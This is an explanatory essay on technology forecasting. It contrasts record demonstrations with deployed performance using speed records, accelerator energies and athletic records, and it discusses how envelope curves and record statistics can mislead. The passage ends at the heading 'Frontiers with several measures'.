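# Record demonstrations and deployed performance in technology forecasting

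## What a performance curve can measure: a record, a product or everyday use

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, when, and how widely people will use them. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, mostly because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the task as predicting "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. It extends a 1969 definition by Joseph Martino, a forecaster in the US Air Force, adding the rate of diffusion because forecasters had since made it part of their work.

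A performance curve plots how well a technology does on one measure against time. It can look like a forecast of both the technology's performance and its spread, but these are separate things to predict. Forecasters call the measure a figure of merit, such as top speed for aircraft or light per watt for lamps. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), a report for the US Defense Department, describes the standard method. The forecaster picks the characteristic that matters most in the use of the technology, collects dated values of it, and plots them, preferably on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant percentage a year makes a straight line. The forecaster then fits a line by formula or by eye and extends it, assuming that the forces behind past progress will keep producing progress at the same rate.

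A single type of device tends to improve quickly for a while and then level off, so forecasters often drew a line, called an envelope curve, over the best values reached by successive technologies that serve the same purpose. In several well-known charts of the 1950s and 1960s, one envelope curve covers propeller aircraft, jets and rockets.

A forecaster who follows the recipe still has to decide whether a value means the best anyone has achieved, the best a customer can buy, or what most users get on an ordinary day. The choice makes little difference for some technologies, but it made a very large difference for speed.

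### Four speeds from 1970

Suppose someone had asked in 1970 how fast people could travel. At least four answers were available.

| Vehicle | Speed | People who had travelled at it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 10 spacecraft, returning from the Moon in May 1969 | about 24,800 mph | 3 |
| X-15 research aircraft, October 1967 | 4,520 mph | 1 |
| SR-71 reconnaissance jet, in Air Force service | roughly 2,000 mph or more | a few hundred at most |
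| Jet airliners such as the Boeing 747, cruising | about 580 mph | most of that year's 300 million or more airline passengers |

The spacecraft figure is the Apollo 10 crew's speed as listed in record books. By the end of 1970, four other crews had returned from the Moon at nearly the same speed, making 14 people in all, since James Lovell made the trip twice. The Air Force kept the SR-71's true top speed secret. President Lyndon Johnson, who announced the aircraft in 1964, said it was more than three times the speed of sound, or around 2,000 mph at the heights where it flew. The airline total is the International Civil Aviation Organization's count of passengers on scheduled services. It counts frequent flyers many times and includes some people in slower propeller aircraft, so it is only a rough guide to how many individuals had cruised at jet speed. It is still about a million times as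 large as the other groups.

The X-15 is the best documented of the four. According to NASA's *X-15 Hypersonic Research Program*, a B-52 bomber carried the single-seat aircraft to about 45,000 feet and released it at more than 500 mph. The rocket engine then burned for 80 to 120 seconds, and the pilot glided down to a dry lakebed. For the record flight on 3 October 1967, Pete Knight flew a modified X-15 with external tanks that added 60 seconds of thrust. Twelve pilots made 199 flights in the three aircraft that North American Aviation built, but only Knight reached 4,520 mph. The last flight took place in October 1968, so nobody could have flown at that speed in an aircraft in 1970, though the figure still belonged on any chart of the fastest flights to date.

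The record was also something of a by-product. The engineers wanted data on heating, stability and control above five times the speed of sound. According to a NASA poster on the programme, the team was not trying to break records, though the X-15 was capable of breaking every speed and altitude record of the time. The highest point on a curve therefore depends partly on what the people who set it were trying to do that day. It may understate what they could have done, and it comes from conditions that no ordinary traveller would meet.

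Knight's flight is a record demonstration, a best result that someone achieves once or a few times, usually under favourable conditions. It showed that flight at 4,520 mph was feasible. Feasible here means only that somebody has done it at least once, at whatever cost. The frontier is the best performance anyone has shown by a given date. The airliners' 580 mph is deployed performance, which is what systems in regular use deliver to their ordinary users. This last term is somewhat ambiguous, because the SR-71 was also in regular use, but its ordinary users were Air Force crews. A forecaster who quotes a deployed figure should therefore say whose experience it describes.

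### The choice of measure

Ranking these vehicles by speed multiplied by the number of people aboard gives a different order from a chart of speed alone. A Boeing 747 with 490 seats filled produced about 284,000 passenger-miles per hour. Apollo 10, with its crew of three, reached about 74,000 at its fastest. The X-15 reached 4,520 and the two-seat SR-71 perhaps 4,000. An airline would care far more about this ranking than about speed alone, and in 1970 the 747 was well ahead of everything else on it.

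In *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, Novick and Pardee (1969) of the RAND Corporation proposed criteria for choosing a figure of merit. It should cover most of the technical progress that the forecaster expects in the field, bear directly on something users need, and be easy for engineers to measure with reasonable accuracy. They preferred a single measure if one would do, and thought that a forecaster could normally handle three or four at most.

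Their last criterion, that the forecaster should know how the measure depends on others, causes the most difficulty. Engineers can design a propulsion system for long life or for high acceleration, but improving one reduces the other to some extent. A chart of the best acceleration achieved could therefore rise for years while each new record-setting engine wore out sooner than the last. Novick and Pardee's remedy was to have the forecaster choose openly how to treat the two measures. The forecaster could hold design life at its current maximum and assume that all progress goes into acceleration, or the reverse; let both rise in a fixed ratio; or work out which one customers wanted more and project that first. An engine that burns for two minutes is adequate for a research aircraft, but an airline needs one that runs for thousands of hours, and a curve of top speeds doesn't show how long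 an engine lasts.

### Novick and Pardee's steps

Even with a well-chosen measure, two points on the same chart can stand for very different achievements. Novick and Pardee complained that readers of a forecast often could not tell how fully developed and tested the promised performance would be by the date shown. A point might mean that an analyst had found no physical law that ruled out the performance, or that a factory had finished its first production run. Those two stages could be several years apart.

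They therefore wrote out the stages that a technical improvement passes through, for forecasters to choose from:

1. Analysis shows that the idea would violate no known physical law.
2. Engineers prove the approach feasible, (a) on paper, (b) in a small or short test, (c) in a full-scale test of full duration, and (d) in enough full-scale, full-duration tests to make an adequate sample.
3. They complete the design of the whole major subsystem, such as an engine.
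4. They thoroughly test a prototype of that subsystem.
5. They integrate the improvement into the total system, (a) on paper, (b) in a first successful test, and (c) through a complete series of tests.
6. They finish redesigning it for production.
7. The production facility is complete.
8. The first units come off the line at quantity rates, ready for delivery.
9. The improvement passes from technical feasibility to commercial profitability, as a good or a service.

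The important rule was to plot every point at the same step. If one point on a curve marks a laboratory test and the next marks a factory delivery, part of the slope between them comes from the change of definition. Curves being compared must also use the same step. A planner who compares forecasts for engines and heat-resistant materials to judge when both will be ready for a new aircraft needs "ready" to mean the same thing in each. Novick and Pardee allowed exceptions if the forecaster marked them clearly.

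In many cases they preferred step 2d, reasoning that a systems engineer can then design the technology into something new. A single success (2c) shows that the technology can work. An adequate number of full-scale tests (2d) also gives some idea of how often it works and how much the results vary, which the engineer has to know before building anything around it. Information from step 8 would reach the engineer years after the decision to use the technology.

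That reasoning fits the readers they had in mind, who were deciding which military research to fund. But someone forecasting how the public will travel needs step 9 or later, and a curve that uses 2d consistently will give dates that are too early. It is hard to tell from the list alone how much too early. Novick and Pardee noted that even an office building, put up from standard steel by experienced contractors, takes two or three years or more from bidding to completion. They also recalled the push-button or automatic gear-shift on the Mitchell and Premier cars of around 1920. Those cars were already on the road, but carmakers took another twenty-five years or so to develop the idea for general use.

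The gear-shift also shows a gap near the end of the list. Step 9 is about profit, which is not quite the same as adoption, the spread of a system into regular use. A firm can make money from a product that few people buy, and an air force can fly a jet every day without anybody profiting from its flights. Martino's own scheme, in his textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*, covers this end of the process in more detail. He divided the life of an innovation into seven stages: scientific findings, laboratory feasibility, an operating prototype, commercial introduction or operational use, widespread adoption, diffusion to other areas, and social and economic impact. His first three stages roughly cover Novick and Pardee's steps 1 to 5. He then has three stages after the product first goes into use, where they have a single line.

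Engineers today are more likely to know technology readiness levels, a nine-level scale that came out of NASA. As INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, describes them, level 4 means that basic components work together in a laboratory, in a fairly crude form compared with the eventual system. At level 5 they work with reasonably realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment, and level 6 requires a model or prototype of the system or subsystem. The top level is a proven system ready for full deployment. The scale mostly grades how realistic a test is, whereas Novick and Pardee's steps 2c and 2d differ in how many tests there have been. The scale also ends before anyone has to buy the technology, so a technology can be at the highest level with hardly any users.

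None of the three schemes was designed to sort speed records, but they can be used that way, and Novick and Pardee's is the most precise. Knight's 4,520 mph flight belongs at about step 2c, one full-scale success. The other 198 flights come closer to 2d, but they were slower. Apollo is harder to place. By the end of 1970 NASA had brought five crews back from the Moon in a complete working system, which is at least step 5c, but no production line was delivering lunar spacecraft to customers. The SR-71 had reached step 8 for its one customer, and step 9 hardly applies to a spy plane. The airliners were at step 9 and had also reached widespread adoption on Martino's scale.

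A single curve through these speeds therefore mixes at least four different steps, and its highest points come from the least developed systems. A chart for 1970 that included only systems at step 9 would have peaked at around 600 mph. Both charts would have been accurate, but the mixed curve is relevant to what a well-funded team might do next, and the step 9 chart to how fast a paying passenger could travel.

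### Two ways for the forecast to fail

A forecaster who extends a curve of records to predict everyday use is predicting both that the records will keep rising and that everyday use will follow them. Either prediction can fail without the other.

The first error is to extend the frontier's past trend without considering limits. The National Materials Advisory Board warned against this "mindless extension of exponential trends" and described a correction: the forecaster identifies a limit, usually physical but sometimes legal or economic, and bends the curve towards it. The board also warned that forecasters sometimes imagine limits that don't exist or mistake temporary limits for permanent ones, so the correction can introduce errors of its own. Funding limits deserve more attention than they tend to get, because a series of records can end well short of any physical limit if nobody will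 pay for the next one.

The second error concerns adoption, and a better estimate of the limit on records does not correct it. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, summarise the best-known account of diffusion, by Everett Rogers. He defined it as the process by which members of a social system adopt an innovation over time, and listed five characteristics that determine how quickly an innovation spreads: its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with what people already do, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how visible its results are. Higher speed can contribute to the first but has little to do with the other four, and the advantage also depends on the fare, the noise and the distance to the airport.

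Forecasters in 1970 could already track everyday use with a separate method, the substitution forecast. As the National Materials Advisory Board describes it, the forecaster plots the share of total use that a new technology has taken from an old one, such as diesel locomotives replacing steam. Performance affects the chart only by influencing what people choose. A weakness of the method is that it assumes a takeover will run to completion once it has begun. It also can't be used until a takeover has begun. In 1970 a forecaster could have drawn a substitution curve for jet airliners replacing propeller ones, but not for passenger travel at the X-15's record speed of 4,520 mph, because no passengers traveled that fast, however many records the X-15 set.

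## How the speed envelope curves were drawn and what they predicted

The easiest of the old speed curves to redraw comes from "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", an essay G. Harry Stine published in a science-fiction magazine in May 1961. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a shortened reprint of the essay, goes through the curve's points one by one. Stine was an American rocket engineer who had worked at the White Sands missile range. By 1961 he worked for a research company in New York, where he had to spot promising new fields early and persuade managers to fund them. He found trend curves useful for both.

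| Stine's date and speed | Kind of performance | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC: walking 4 mph, running about 10 mph | Routine | Good sprinters exceed 20 mph |
| 2000 BC: horse, about 30 mph | Fast but ordinary gallop | Racehorses exceed 40 mph |
| 1800: ship, about 40 mph | None; no such ship existed | The fastest clippers of the 1850s claimed about 25 mph |
| 1830: Stephenson's locomotive, 10 mph | Routine | Stephenson's *Rocket* had reached nearly 30 mph in trials in 1829 |
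| 1905: Pennsylvania Special, 128 mph | Single run | Disputed |
| 1903: aeroplane, 30 mph | First flights of an experimental aircraft | Roughly right as speed through the air; much slower over the ground, because of a headwind |
| 1920s: aeroplane, 200 mph | Racing aircraft | Passed in 1921; the record was above 350 mph by 1929 |
| Late 1930s: aeroplane, 500 mph | Aircraft built for records | The official record in 1939 was 469 mph |
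| 1947: Mach 1, the speed of sound | Research aircraft, the Bell X-1 | Correct |
| 1952: Mach 2 | Research aircraft, the Douglas Skyrocket | November 1953 |
| By 1961: orbital and escape speed, uncrewed | Satellites and probes on converted military missiles | Correct |
| 1961: orbital speed, crewed | Stine's forecast | Correct; Yuri Gagarin flew in April 1961, on a converted missile |

Some of the errors hardly matter on a chart that covers 32,000 years. For example, Stine dated Scott Crossfield's Mach 2 flight in the Skyrocket about a year too early. The error about the ship is more serious, because 40 mph is about 35 knots, and the first vessels to go that fast were steam-turbine craft at the end of the nineteenth century.

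The change in the kind of performance plotted distorts the trend more. Stine's early points are mostly speeds that an ordinary person or horse could manage, and his later ones are records. On his figures, trains became almost thirteen times as fast between 1830 and 1905. The ratio is a little over four between the best runs of each period, the *Rocket* in its trials and the Pennsylvania Special, and about five between routine speeds. The other two-thirds or so of the rise comes from starting with an everyday speed and finishing with a record. Novick and Pardee's rule of plotting every point at the same step would have prevented this.

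### The 1905 train

The Pennsylvania Railroad claimed that on 12 June 1905 its locomotive No. 7002 covered three miles in Ohio in 85 seconds, an average of 127.1 mph, while making up lost time with the New York to Chicago express. A caption from the 1949 Chicago Railroad Fair, preserved in the Joseph A. Smith Collection's *World's Fastest Locomotive* (2019), still described it as the fastest run any train had ever made.

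Railway historians have been more skeptical. Railway Wonders of the World's *High-Speed Runs on Railways* gives the speed as 127.7 mph and groups the run with other American claims that have "little or no acceptable evidence". Over so short a distance, each second of timing error changes the calculated speed by about 1.5 mph, and an error of 23 seconds would lower it to 100 mph. The British locomotive *Mallard* set the accepted steam record in 1938 at 126 mph, slightly below the claimed speed, with a streamlined body and on a downhill track.

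A trial run with the express's intended equipment gives a better idea of what the train could do. The New Zealand Herald's *American Railway Record* (1905) reported that a speed indicator in one of the cars showed 92 mph for almost three miles. The average for the whole trip, which is what a passenger would have noticed, was 52.8 mph. The newspaper called it the fastest ever between the two cities.

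Stine could have replaced the Pennsylvania claim with a well-documented record at nearly the same point on the curve. An experimental electric railcar built by the German company AEG reached about 130 mph near Berlin in October 1903. He also argued that each kind of vehicle gets faster rapidly at first and then levels off at its practical limit, until a new kind takes over. But trains had not levelled off in 1905. The railway part of his curve ends at 128 mph because he left out later trains, such as the French electric locomotive that reached about 205 mph in 1955, six years before his essay.

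### How the line reached infinity in 1982

On ordinary graph paper, Stine's curve stays almost flat for thousands of years and then rises steeply, which looks like exponential growth. To check, he replotted the points on semi-log paper, which has a logarithmic scale for speed only and turns exponential growth into a straight line. The curve still bent upward, so speed's percentage growth rate was rising. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, called the graph "superexponential".

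Stine then changed the time axis as well, to what he called a reverse-log scale, which compresses the distant past and stretches out recent years. By his account, the line still turned upward, and he took this as a sign that things were happening much faster than people believed.

The reversed logarithmic scale in that last step counts the years left before an end date, which the person drawing the chart has to choose. A straight rising line on this scale represents a speed that becomes infinite at the end date, and a line that bends upward represents one that becomes infinite on or before it. By using this scale, Stine assumed that speed would become infinite and left only the date to be determined.

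The simplest curve that behaves this way is a hyperbola:

v = C / (T − t)

Here v is speed, t is the year, C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed grows without limit. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so the speed is finite at every date.

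Two points are enough to fix the date of infinity. If the speed was v₁ in year t₁ and v₂ in year t₂, and r is the ratio v₂/v₁, then

T = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) / (r − 1)

A hyperbola can be drawn through Mach 1, roughly 700 mph, in October 1947 and orbital speed, about 17,500 mph, in April 1961. The second speed is 25 times the first and came 13.5 years later, so the curve reaches infinite speed 13.5/24 of a year after Gagarin's flight, in November 1961. A hyperbola through Stine's two train speeds, 10 mph in 1830 and 128 mph in 1905, reaches infinite speed in 1911.

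Those dates are absurd, but a forecaster can easily get more plausible ones by raising (T − t) to a power. With the same two points, 1947 and 1961, squaring it moves the date of infinite speed to 1964, and using the fourth power moves it to 1972. A power between six and seven gives 1982. All of these curves pass exactly through both points. Stine gave no equation for his line and may well have drawn it by eye, but the same problem applies. A forecaster who chooses this kind of curve will always get a date for infinite speed, and the data only help determine which date it is.

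Stine wrote that he had no idea how anyone would achieve the near-infinite speed that the curve predicted for 1982. He trusted the curve anyway and concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way, probably within a few years. He added that 1982 might be too conservative. From other curves, he predicted that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

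In 1982 the fastest travellers were crews in Earth orbit, at about 17,500 mph, slower than the Apollo astronauts had gone in 1969. The Australian writer Damien Broderick suspected that Stine was deliberately provoking his readers, but still called the curves "totally bogus" in *STINE* (1997) because they joined four or five unrelated histories into one line.

That criticism goes a little too far. Envelope curves are meant to join different technologies, and this makes sense when the technologies do the same job. Trains took passengers from horse-drawn coaches, and aeroplanes took them from trains. But orbital rockets did not compete with airliners for passengers, so the last and steepest part of Stine's curve describes a different activity, even though it is still measured in miles per hour.

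Stine had come across this distinction before. In an earlier article, he presented Air Force colonel William O. Davis's view that a practical transport system must be "suitable for an aged grandmother visiting her grandchildren". That standard concerns deployed performance, and none of the last six entries in the table would meet it.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

Stine's best argument for his method was an account of a successful forecast. He wrote that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. From it, he said, officers predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape speed, about 25,000 mph, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe escaped the Earth's gravity in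 January 1959. If his account is accurate, the officers made their forecast four years ahead and were right to within months.

Stine appears to be the only source for the story, which he told more than three years after Sputnik. No one seems to have found the original chart or an independent account of it. Stine may have heard the story from Davis, a former chief of the office, with whom he worked closely in New York.

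Davis, however, did not mention the speed curve in his 1956 article on crewed space flight for the trade magazine Missiles and Rockets, though it was an obvious place to use it. Writing while still at the office, he listed what such flight would need: reusable vehicles, gentle acceleration, a safe return after a power failure, and a reasonable cost. He thought that solving the engineering problems of putting a person in space "might well take fifty years" with existing missile concepts, though new concepts would probably be quicker. Gagarin went into space on a converted missile less than five years later. Davis was writing about people and the 1953 forecast was probably about machines, so the two do not strictly conflict, but it seems unlikely that the curve influenced him much.

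The date of the chart also matters because the White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Anyone who drew or redrew a curve after the announcement could have taken the predicted date for satellites from a newspaper.

The answer was much less obvious in 1953. The German V-2 missile had reached about 3,500 mph in 1942, and an American two-stage rocket reached about 5,150 mph in 1949. An exponential curve through those two points reaches orbital speed in the second half of the 1960s. The officers would have needed a steeper curve, or inside knowledge of missile programmes, to arrive at late 1957.

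There is better evidence that experts of the time were too cautious. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine himself, who supposedly had the Air Force curve to draw on, predicted 1967.

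The aeronautical engineer Francis Clauser (1967) thought such caution was a habit. In *Conservatives*, he argued that people who check old forecasts of aircraft speed, engine power or radar range always find that engineers guessed too low. Engineers see such hard problems in front of them, he wrote, that they imagine a natural barrier ahead and expect the curve to flatten.

This is a fair account of the 1950s, but extending a curve was not the only way to improve the forecasts. In January 1960 *Look* again pooled the opinions of well-informed people, and this time there were funded programmes to ask about. It correctly predicted men in orbit by the end of 1961 and a Moon landing between 1967 and 1969. Clauser was also unlucky in his timing. Two years after his remarks, the Apollo 10 crew set a speed record that no other crew broke for at least half a century.

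### Ayres's envelope

The American physicist Robert Ayres developed a more careful version of the method in a 1968 book chapter and a 1969 textbook. Hawxhurst's *Net Technical Assessment* (1974), a study for the US Defense Department's research agency, explains how this version works.

Ayres called the performance of a single approach a microvariable, and the overall capability, whichever approach supplies it, a macrovariable. For example, wood, steel, aluminium and composites each have a short curve for the strength of aircraft materials at a given weight, and the macrovariable is the envelope over all four curves. He called a switch to a better approach, which lets the envelope keep rising, an escalation.

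A forecaster who looks only at the current technology will therefore tend to guess too low. Extending the short curve for steel, for example, does not account for composites. A forecaster who extends the envelope instead assumes that replacements will keep appearing at about the usual rate, without having to know what they will be. Hawxhurst still suggests listing some plausible candidates, so that planners have something to fund.

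Ayres also wanted forecasters to find the theoretical limit of whatever they were measuring and draw the envelope curve in relation to it. For speed, that limit is the speed of light, about 670 million mph. Hawxhurst shows the same speed data plotted in two ways and calls forecasts from the first chart invalid because its curve goes to infinity.

A forecaster can build in the limit by plotting v / (c − v), where v is speed and c is the speed of light. This quantity can grow forever while v stays below c, so extending the chart could never produce a forecast of infinite speed in 1982.

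The correction would not have helped much with the actual forecast. Apollo 10's speed was about one 27,000th of the speed of light. That far below the limit, the corrected chart and an ordinary one have practically the same shape, and neither shows a plateau in 1969. Speeds stopped rising because nobody was willing to pay to send people faster after the Moon landings, and no physicist could have calculated that limit.

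Hawxhurst also gives an example of a misleading limit, the maximum energy a pound of chemical fuel can contain. A forecaster who applied this limit to bombs would have failed to predict nuclear weapons.

Another of Ayres's charts plots the power of the largest weapons from gunpowder shells to the hydrogen bomb, and the curve rises almost vertically, much like Stine's. Hawxhurst treats explosive power as a poorly chosen measure. Bigger explosions soon stop being more useful because they concentrate too much energy in one place. Planners would learn more from something like the area affected per pound of bomb. Top speed has much the same weakness as a measure of travel.

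Ayres early on defended envelope curves by arguing that large systems have inertia. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) cited that defence when he set out the case for continued economic growth, which was that the economy has so much inertia that past trends are more likely to continue than to break. He then explained why he had come to doubt that case. He argued that several of the forces behind past growth were running out, and that engineers had made their greatest gains in turning fuel into useful work before 1970. He no longer thought that anyone could take exponential growth until 2100 for granted.

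The inertia argument is strongest when many firms and inventors are advancing a technology independently, since some will carry on if others stop. This has been true of computer chips for decades, but from the late 1950s crewed speed records depended on two governments, and one budget decision could end the series.

### A million MeV by 1975

Particle accelerators were a tougher test of the envelope method. These machines drive particles to high energies, measured in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Ayres plotted the energies that successive types, from electrostatic generators to synchrotrons, reached between 1930 and 1960. As each type levelled off, another took over at a higher energy. Hawxhurst extended the envelope and predicted about 1,000,000 MeV for 1970 to 1975.

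In April 1974, Hawxhurst reported that this had not happened and blamed cost, saying that accelerators now took "a significant fraction of a gross national product". That was a huge exaggeration, since the largest one, at what is now Fermilab near Chicago, cost about $250 million, or about 0.02% of one year's US output. By the end of 1972 it had reached 400,000 MeV, so the envelope was too high by a factor of two and a half. Fermilab's next machine, the Tevatron, reached 900,000 MeV in the mid-1980s. The forecast was about a decade early, which is a respectable result for a measure that had grown more than ten-thousandfold in thirty years.

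Although the envelope failed in the early 1970s as a forecast of beam energy, it held for the energy available in collisions. In 1971 the European laboratory CERN began colliding two beams of protons head-on, which wastes far less energy than firing one beam at a stationary target. Each beam carried only about 26,000 MeV, but a machine with a fixed target would have needed roughly 1,500,000 MeV to produce equally violent collisions. Colliding beams were the kind of escalation Ayres had in mind, but a chart of beam energy did not show the gain.

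Hawxhurst was still right that money would become the main obstacle. Physicists knew how to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas designed for 20,000,000 MeV in each beam. It is missing from the curve because the US Congress cancelled it in 1993, when it was half-built and its estimated cost had passed $10 billion.

### Later speed curves

By the 1980s researchers were comparing speed curves more formally. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) evaluated eight forecasting models on the same series. By then, nobody had flown an aeroplane faster than Pete Knight had flown the X-15 in 1967, and the official jet record, 2,193 mph by an SR-71, dated from 1976. With data only up to 1967, a model in which speed keeps climbing and one in which it levels off can both look reasonable, because only the later years distinguish them.

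In the early 2010s, George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, revived a conditional version of the old extrapolation. At a conference on interstellar travel, he showed a slide of the top speed of human vehicles. According to the writer Kevin Kelly in The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, the line rises steadily for a couple of centuries and then is flat for the last few decades. Whitesides pointed out that if tenfold increases resumed, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060.

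Kelly gives the current top speed as 14,000 mph, for a space probe. This is too low, since Apollo 10 had carried people at about 24,800 mph and several probes had gone faster still, but the starting point makes little difference to the argument. Getting from Apollo 10's speed to the speed of light takes almost four and a half tenfold increases, which would mean one every 11 years between 2011 and 2060. Between the first aeroplane in 1903 and Apollo 10 in 1969, each tenfold increase took about 22 years. Between the X-1 in 1947 and Gagarin's flight in 1961 it took only about ten, but that burst lasted less than 14 years. "Resuming" the old trend would therefore mean nearly matching the pace of that burst for half a century.

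Kelly bet against reaching light speed this century. He noted that most technologies with a long run of rapid doublings handle information, and that energy technologies, such as transport and batteries, generally improve far more slowly. Speed is especially hard to increase because, well below light speed, making a vehicle ten times as fast takes a hundred times the kinetic energy, and close to light speed the energy needed rises even faster.

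## What the best result says about typical results

Stine's later points were records, and a record is the largest value in a set of results. Unlike an average, the largest value rises as attempts accumulate, even if nobody gets better at the task. The size of the rise depends on the number of attempts and how widely the results vary, neither of which a chart of records usually shows.

### Records without progress

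Suppose that a team makes a series of comparable attempts at something while its ability stays the same, so that good and bad results come in random order. The first attempt is automatically a record. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it. The third sets a record only if it is the best of the three, and since each of the three is equally likely to be the best, its chance is one in three. In general, attempt number n has a 1/n chance of setting a record. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these chances to get the expected number of records in n attempts:

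1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For 100 attempts, this comes to about 5.2. The number is the same for javelin throws and rainfall, as long as exact ties are rare.

How high the records go depends on how the results are distributed. If results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110. In *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, gives the expected distance between the worst and best results for samples of various sizes. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the expected best result is half that distance above the mean.

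| Attempts | Expected number of records | Expected best result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 132 | 100 |

If results are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the total number of attempts grows tenfold every decade from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the expected record rises from about 115 to 125 to 132. Most readers would take a chart of these records for progress, even though the average result hasn't changed. The average also can't be inferred from the record alone, because 132 is about what to expect from 1,000 attempts that average 100 or, with the same standard deviation, from only ten attempts that average 117.

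In *Evolution of Athletic Records*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007) studied men's results in 22 events at the German championships. They calculated the mean and spread of the yearly best results in each event from 1973 to 1984, then predicted the best result of the next twelve years, assuming that nothing would change. In the 100 metres, the yearly best averaged 10.35 seconds in both periods. The predicted fastest time for the later period was 10.15 seconds, and the actual one was 10.16. The fastest time was almost a fifth of a second better than the average yearly best, even though that average had not changed.

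Results clearly beat predictions in only four events: the discus, the 110-metre hurdles, and the 20 km and 50 km walks. Gembris and colleagues count these as real progress, but athletes from the former East Germany were prominent in three of the four after Germany reunified in 1990. Some of the improvement therefore came from a change in who could enter. Gembris and colleagues found improvement more often in worldwide results, in 20–50% of events.

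The number of records can also help separate progress from chance. Wergen (2012) explains in *Records in stochastic processes* that if typical results rise steadily, the chance of a new record stops shrinking and settles at a constant level. Fifteen records in 100 attempts would be very hard to explain without real improvement. Wergen and co-workers applied this test to daily temperatures at 202 European weather stations and found around 40% more heat records between 1975 and 2005 than a stable climate would have produced.

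The test works well for weather because a station takes one reading for each date every year, so the number of attempts is known. Wergen points out that the number is rarely known in sport, where old leaderboards list only the best performances. Technology has the same problem, since companies don't usually announce the prototypes that failed to beat last year's model.

In the bell-curve example, however, even a million attempts would give an expected best of only about 149, so a record that doubles almost certainly reflects some real change and not just chance. That inference is unsafe for activities in which a few results are far larger than all the others, such as the box-office takings of films. If the share of results above a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, a hundred times as many attempts will produce a record about ten times as large.

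The X-15 fits the random-order model poorly. Its pilots worked up to higher speeds in stages, and the gap between Pete Knight's record and an ordinary flight came mostly from planning. The formulas are more useful where results vary for reasons nobody controls, as when a laboratory reports the best of many runs by an AI model.

### A curve that cannot fall

Each point on a record curve is the best result so far, so the curve cannot fall. Gembris and colleagues note that a decline in performance would leave the record unchanged.

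A world record doesn't show when later results get worse, as they did in the hammer throw. Yuriy Sedykh of the Soviet Union set a record of 86.74 metres in 1986, and it stood throughout the 1990s. From the yearly bests of the 1980s, Gembris and colleagues calculated that the longest throw of the 1990s should be about 86.8 metres, but it was 84.6. Drug testing is a likely reason, since Wergen reports that throwers set almost no records once laboratories could detect anabolic drugs in urine.

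Something similar happened to human speed. The record still stood after the last Apollo crew returned from the Moon in December 1972, but nobody left Earth orbit for more than fifty years, so the fastest anyone travelled during that time was about 30% lower. NASA had closed the production lines for its Moon rocket and could not have repeated the Apollo flights without years of work. A forecaster in 1990 who looked only at the record would have thought the technology had merely stopped improving, when much of it had been lost.

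Records often go many years with little or no improvement. AI Impacts, a research group that compiles record series, counts three plateaus in a century of land speed records: 12 years from 1909, 24 from 1939 and 27 from 1970. The record rose slightly during the last two, when John Cobb added about 25 mph in 1947 and Richard Noble added about 11 mph in 1983. Together, the plateaus cover more than 60 of the 100 years. The curve alone doesn't show whether drivers kept trying and failing during the plateaus or had mostly stopped trying.

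An easy remedy is to plot each year's best result alongside the record. For human speed, the yearly series would drop sharply in 1973.

### What a record costs on other measures

A technology that sets a record on one measure often does worse on another. Novick and Pardee, for example, describe a conflict between an engine's acceleration and its working life. An invented set of four engines shows what a forecaster misses by plotting only acceleration.

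| Engine | Year | Acceleration (g) | Design life (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1950 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 1955 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 1960 | 18 | 80 |
| D | 1965 | 30 | 10 |

Record acceleration triples in 15 years on a chart that runs through engines A, B and D, while design life falls by nine-tenths over the same points. Engine C doesn't appear on the chart because B had already reached a higher acceleration, and it doesn't hold the record for design life either. But for a customer who needs an engine to last 80 hours, C is the only advance in the table. It raises the best acceleration available to that customer from 10 g to 18 g.

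A forecaster can combine the measures into one score, but then has to decide how much each one matters. Novick and Pardee suggested simple weights from 1 to 3, reasoning that a measure more than three times as important as the others might as well be used alone. Suppose we express each engine's acceleration and life as multiples of engine A's. With equal weights, D comes first, 55% ahead of A. If life counts three times as much as acceleration, C comes first and D, which was supposed to be an improvement on A, scores below it.

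*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability for simplicity, but acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. Many charts of AI progress also omit cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models, while the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Both trends matter to buyers, but a chart of top scores doesn't show them.

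### Frontiers with several measures

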